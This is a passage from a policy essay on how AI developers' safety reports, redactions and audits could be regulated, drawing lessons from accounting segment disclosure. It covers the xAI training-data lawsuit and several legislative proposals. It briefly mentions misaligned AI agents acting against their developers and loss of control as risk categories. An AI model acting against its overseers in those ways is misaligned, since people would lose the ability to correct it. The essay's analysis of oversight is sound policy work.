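| Michigan | Attorney General | Yes |
| Illinois | Attorney General | Yes |

Even where officials could ask for the full text, the drafts did not require them to, and did not specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. Auditors chosen by the developer would have checked redactions as one part of a much larger job. The European AI Office receives the full documents, so an official there can compare them with a developer's public summary without first suspecting that something is missing.

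The legal definition of a trade secret is also very broad, covering almost any information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret. Hattingh notes that this can include "knowledge of what does not work". A developer that spent $5 million on a safeguard that failed could plausibly argue that the failure is a trade secret, since a competitor who read about it would save $5 million. The exemption can therefore legally cover embarrassing results.

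Some honest redactions would also defeat the purpose of a framework. If a developer invents a test that competitors could copy from the basic idea alone, it may have to redact the whole description. Outsiders then couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh proposed that a developer should not be able to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and argued that states should say so early. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy without compensating the company. The agency could publish data submitted after the law changed and the promise no longer applied. If AI laws promise developers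 secrecy now, later legislators may have to compensate them for breaking that promise.

### xAI's fight over training data

xAI is already testing how far this protection goes. California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

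xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models.

California replies that it is asking for facts about a product, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than opinions, and that these facts help people compare AI systems. It also says that xAI has not identified any trade secret the company would have to publish. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, also sides with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)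 argues that courts should review laws like this one leniently when those laws help accurate product information circulate.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had not described its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. He rejected the property claim only "as pled", in a passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), which left room for a better argument.

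xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law temporarily, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whoever wins. Meanwhile, xAI still has to comply.

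OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data without suing. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that xAI therefore needs to explain why its position is different. This is a fair challenge, but the summaries may be easy to publish because they contain so little. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. Neither summary would help a competitor much or tell an illustrator whether a particular drawing was in the training data.

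More detailed disclosure of training data could matter for safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best way to prevent models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell from a broad summary of the data whether a developer has done this.

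The court put the burden of proof on xAI. A developer using the redaction clauses that Hattingh studied would be in a much easier position, because it could redact text first and would have to defend the decision only if challenged.

### Commercial value, misuse and embarrassment

An AI developer may withhold a passage because competitors could profit from it, because attackers could use it, or because it makes the developer look bad. All three reasons can apply to the same passage. Suppose a developer invents an automated way to attack its own filter and uses it to try 1,000 disguised questions about pathogens. The filter misses 380, nearly all of which use one trick. A passage describing this test could help competitors copy the method, show attackers the trick, and embarrass the developer by revealing how often the filter failed.

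In this case the developer could black out the method and the trick but publish the failure rate. The rate might encourage a few attackers to try, but it would not tell them how to succeed. If the developer blacks out the whole passage, its stated reason may be true of the method and the trick but not of the failure rate. An official who reads the full text can check this fairly easily.

Other evidence would help to judge whether a redaction protects what the developer says it does:

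| Claimed reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | The developer restricts access even among its own staff | Competitors already publish the same kind of detail |
| Danger of misuse | The text would make an attack easier, and the weakness still exists | The developer has fixed the weakness but still hides the result |

Embarrassment is harder to prove, because no developer will give it as a reason for a redaction. An official could look for it by comparing many redactions, much as Bao and colleagues did. Suppose a developer redacts 3 of its 30 good test results and 6 of its 10 bad ones, or 10% of the good and 60% of the bad. This difference alone would not prove that the developer was avoiding embarrassment, since a failed safeguard is often more dangerous to describe than a successful one. But if the developer redacts failures just as often after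 fixing them, the danger of misuse explains much less of the difference.

Insider share sales, a useful clue in Boone's study, would be a poor guide here because a developer's staff could know that its model might help a stranger make a weapon and still keep their shares.

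## Which reporting rules would leave AI developers least room to obscure risk?

A law on AI reporting has to settle what each report covers, who chooses the headings, whether the public version must match the internal one, who checks it, and which companies have to comply. Accounting has a lesson on each point, though some only partly fit AI.

### What should a report cover, and when?

Listed companies report on fixed dates, whether or not they have launched anything. Most AI safety reports instead come out with a new model. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and it could already have been stolen or done damage inside the company. Tying reports to releases also rushes the work, because a company in a hurry to launch will want its safety report finished by launch day, even if it lacks detail.

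Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, would also require a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, as well as any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. A similar report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same four weeks, which makes it harder for a company to choose a time when its models look safer.

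The main problem with fixed dates is that reports can come too late. A developer that releases a model every six weeks could release about four between half-yearly reports. A report on an old model is good evidence about a new one only while progress is gradual. Anthropic would therefore still require a system card when a developer releases a materially more capable model or weakens its safeguards. But the developer would decide which internal models were "substantially riskier". A fixed capability threshold would leave less room for argument, but it would also show competitors how far ahead a developer was, so the details might have to go through a confidential channel.

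Anthropic's chief executive would require risk assessments earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, and the first would require an assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, as Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. An assessment at the start of training can only be a forecast, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An assessment before internal use would be more informative, but it would bring back the pressure to rush, this time from colleagues waiting to use the model rather than from customers.

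Incidents need a separate reporting deadline. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, warn that reporting on a fixed schedule can delay important news. They prefer the SEC's Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce major events within four business days.

### Who should choose the headings?

When accounting rules moved from industry segments to the segments management uses internally, the figures became more relevant but harder to compare. If the law set the headings for AI risk reports, a developer could not merge a bad result on one risk with good results on others, and readers could compare developers.

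But a fixed list can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed that every developer's framework should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. By June 2026, Anthropic's list was biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A law that required only the first list would not have made developers report on hacking, the main worry about Claude Mythos Preview nine months after the proposal.

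A law could fix, for a year or two, the headings developers report under and leave the choice of tests open. It could also require a developer that changes tests to run its previous model on the new one, much as companies must restate earlier figures when they change their reporting segments. Suppose a model fails 30% of an old safety test and its successor fails 12% of a new one. If the old model also failed 12% of the new test, readers would know that the test had become easier and the model no safer. Running the old model again would usually take little extra work, since the developer still has it.

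### Should the public report match the internal one?

Under the management approach, internal documents such as PACCAR's board slides can show that a company has left out a segment. Amodei has admitted that AI reports lack this check, writing in September of Anthropic's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

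Anthropic's framework contains a possible test. Someone who reads only the public risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk to someone who has all the developer's information. If a board learns that two of nine internal reviewers thought a model was too dangerous to release, a public report that mentions only that the review process approved the model would be true but would probably fail this test.

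An outsider who sees both versions can apply the test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Under a matching rule, executives may ask for less information. Botosan made this objection to the 2023 segment amendment, and it is more serious for AI. Chief executives would find it harder to run a company without each division's profit figures, but they can sell a model without seeing how often its safeguards fail. Staff may also write fewer candid memos if they expect outsiders to read them. A matching rule therefore needs to list the minimum information the board must receive. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to voluntary reporting,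 goes partway by suggesting that companies disclose what AI information reaches the board and how problems are reported to it.

### Who should check?

Investors could not tell from public segment reports why companies had combined businesses into one segment, but researchers with access to Census records could look for patterns. Like those investors, most readers of AI reports have only what the company publishes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

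There are three main ways to improve on this:

| Who checks | What they could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor who visits once a year | Broken promises and missing documents | May approve a framework that requires very little |
| Evaluators working inside the developer | Problems that never reach a report | May come to think like their colleagues |
| An authority holding all test records | A pattern of publishing good results and withholding bad ones | Needs skilled staff, and would be a target for spies |

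Amodei wants evaluators to have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Evaluators with this access could notice a test that the developer planned and then quietly cancelled, which an auditor reading finished documents would probably miss. An authority could compare developers, which evaluators inside one company can't do. Combining such evaluators with an authority would leave developers the least room to conceal risk.

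A developer that can choose its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. But the government would have to keep up with every release. Under the federal proposal that Khan analyses, a developer could release its model anyway if the government's testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed office would check very little.

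### Which companies should have to report?

A percentage threshold lets a company hide more as it grows. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss argued in the Gulf Times that the largest technology companies can keep products with over $20 billion in sales below the 10% segment tests. They would require detailed accounts for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, such as Apple's AirPods. For free products, they would require usage figures for any with more than a set number of monthly users.

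These thresholds are for financial reporting, and they work less well for AI risk because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. Mythos Preview was not on general sale when Anthropic warned about it. SpaceX's whole AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, too little to meet a $5 billion test, and Morningstar puts its share of company revenue at 6.7% without X's older advertising business, or about $1.25 billion. Yet the segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion. Proposals for AI laws accordingly look at computing power or spending as well:

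| Law or proposal | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, fullest duties | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Anthropic, 2025 (examples only) | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10^25 training operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |

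The case for exempting small developers is that they have fewer staff to write reports and usually build less capable models. But if dangerous models become cheaper to train, a small developer could build one without having to report it. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. With such a threshold, however, somebody would have to test a model to find out whether its developer must report on it.

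California will be slow to adjust its thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the Legislature.

Separate financial accounts for each large product would be useful to investors, although companies could argue about what counts as one product, and shared training costs would make the profit figures uncertain.

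### The competing programmes

The AI Disclosures Project proposes adding AI incidents and risks to the reports that securities law already requires. Strauss and colleagues take as their model the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they say has made reports of cyber incidents much more timely and comparable. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that the filings almost exclusively concerned commercial ventures such as licensing deals.

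This programme could use existing courts and forms and an experienced regulator. Anthropic was private when Strauss and colleagues proposed the programme, but has since filed with the SEC to sell shares to the public. The programme's weakness is still its focus on investors. If a model breaks into somebody else's computers and the developer loses little, the developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it does not have to file.

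Anthropic's 2025 programme was lighter. It would require large developers to publish a framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so whistleblower laws would protect employees who exposed a lie. Anthropic argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because tests go out of date within months, and that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they now make voluntarily. The programme was a sensible way to preserve good practices, but it required little that Anthropic was not already doing and left developers to set most of their own standards.

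By June 2026, Amodei thought it was "time to go beyond transparency" and regulate AI more as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His November proposals would require testing by the government or licensed outsiders and let the government block a model's release or internal use. They would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI and moderate the pace of progress across the industry. As a first step, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models.

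These proposals address what should happen when a candid report describes an unacceptable danger, which disclosure alone doesn't settle. Critics doubt that Amodei should design the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei also says no one should trust self-regulation as a complete answer, so the disagreement is partly about who writes the rules.

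How far federal law should override state law is also disputed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave companies liable for harm. But a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than no bill (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

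Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, objects to most of these mandates. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the firm, Perault argues that a large company can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have one. Mandates could therefore leave the market more concentrated. Perault would instead require a short fact sheet with each new base model, listing details such as its release date, supported languages, the date its training data ends and its scores on standard tests.

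Size thresholds largely answer the complaint about start-ups, as long as legislators keep them high. Perault's constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made companies assess possible harms to children, partly because it forced them to give opinions. The court also held that the First Amendment limits which reports the government can require, even if only the government would see them. Courts could strike down a duty to predict catastrophic risk for the same reason, even if the predictions were confidential. A duty to report how many attacks got past a filter seems safer, because that number is a fact. But the fact sheet would add almost no information about danger, since nearly all the large developers already publish its most substantial item, capability scores.

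Others think disclosure achieves little without duties to act. Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* lists ways it can fail: readers may not understand the information or may have no safer product to switch to, and companies may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk. Financial reporting took decades to become useful. The laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise reports or cover railroads and banks. Graham still considers disclosure worth starting if regulators keep revising it. If AI keeps advancing at its current speed, its regulators will have much less time to learn than the SEC had.

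### Where the comparison with accounting fails

A company reports each segment's profit in money and must reconcile these figures to its total profit. If it leaves out a business that earned $50 million, the remaining figures fall $50 million short. Nobody can add the risk of a pandemic to the risk of a cyberattack and compare the sum with a known total, so a system card that leaves out a risk can look complete. However, a developer can reconcile counts. It could publish how many tests it ran and how many of the results it reported in full, summarised or withheld. In its suit against OpenAI, California similarly compared the incidents OpenAI had allegedly acknowledged with those it had made public. A developer could still inflate its counts by splitting one easy test into ten.

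Investors can sell shares in a risky company, but bystanders have no similar way to escape an AI risk. This weakens the case for relying on market pressure, and for using investors' interests to decide what is important enough to report. Partnership on AI distinguishes financial materiality from "impact materiality", which covers effects on people, society and the environment. Impact materiality is the better test for catastrophic risks. As in accounting, the information must still reach someone who can use it. For AI, that will often be an official with the power to delay a release, or a hospital or software maker that can prepare.

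A company that hides a segment's loss knows about the loss, at least under its own accounting. An AI developer may not know whether its model could help make a weapon, because a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. A rule that developers must publish what management knows is therefore weaker for AI, and could even reward developers for not finding out. It would work better if developers also had to run certain tests and list any important ones they had not run. Developers could also report facts about each test, such as how long it lasted and who ran it, so that readers could judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

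Segment rules allow no exemption for competitive harm. It would be reckless to apply the same rule to instructions for defeating a safeguard, so AI developers need some right to withhold them. A developer can still disclose that a test took place and usually whether the safeguard failed, while an authority sees the full text. In its February to March report, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this, but METR had seen the redacted passages and did not work for the companies it was assessing.
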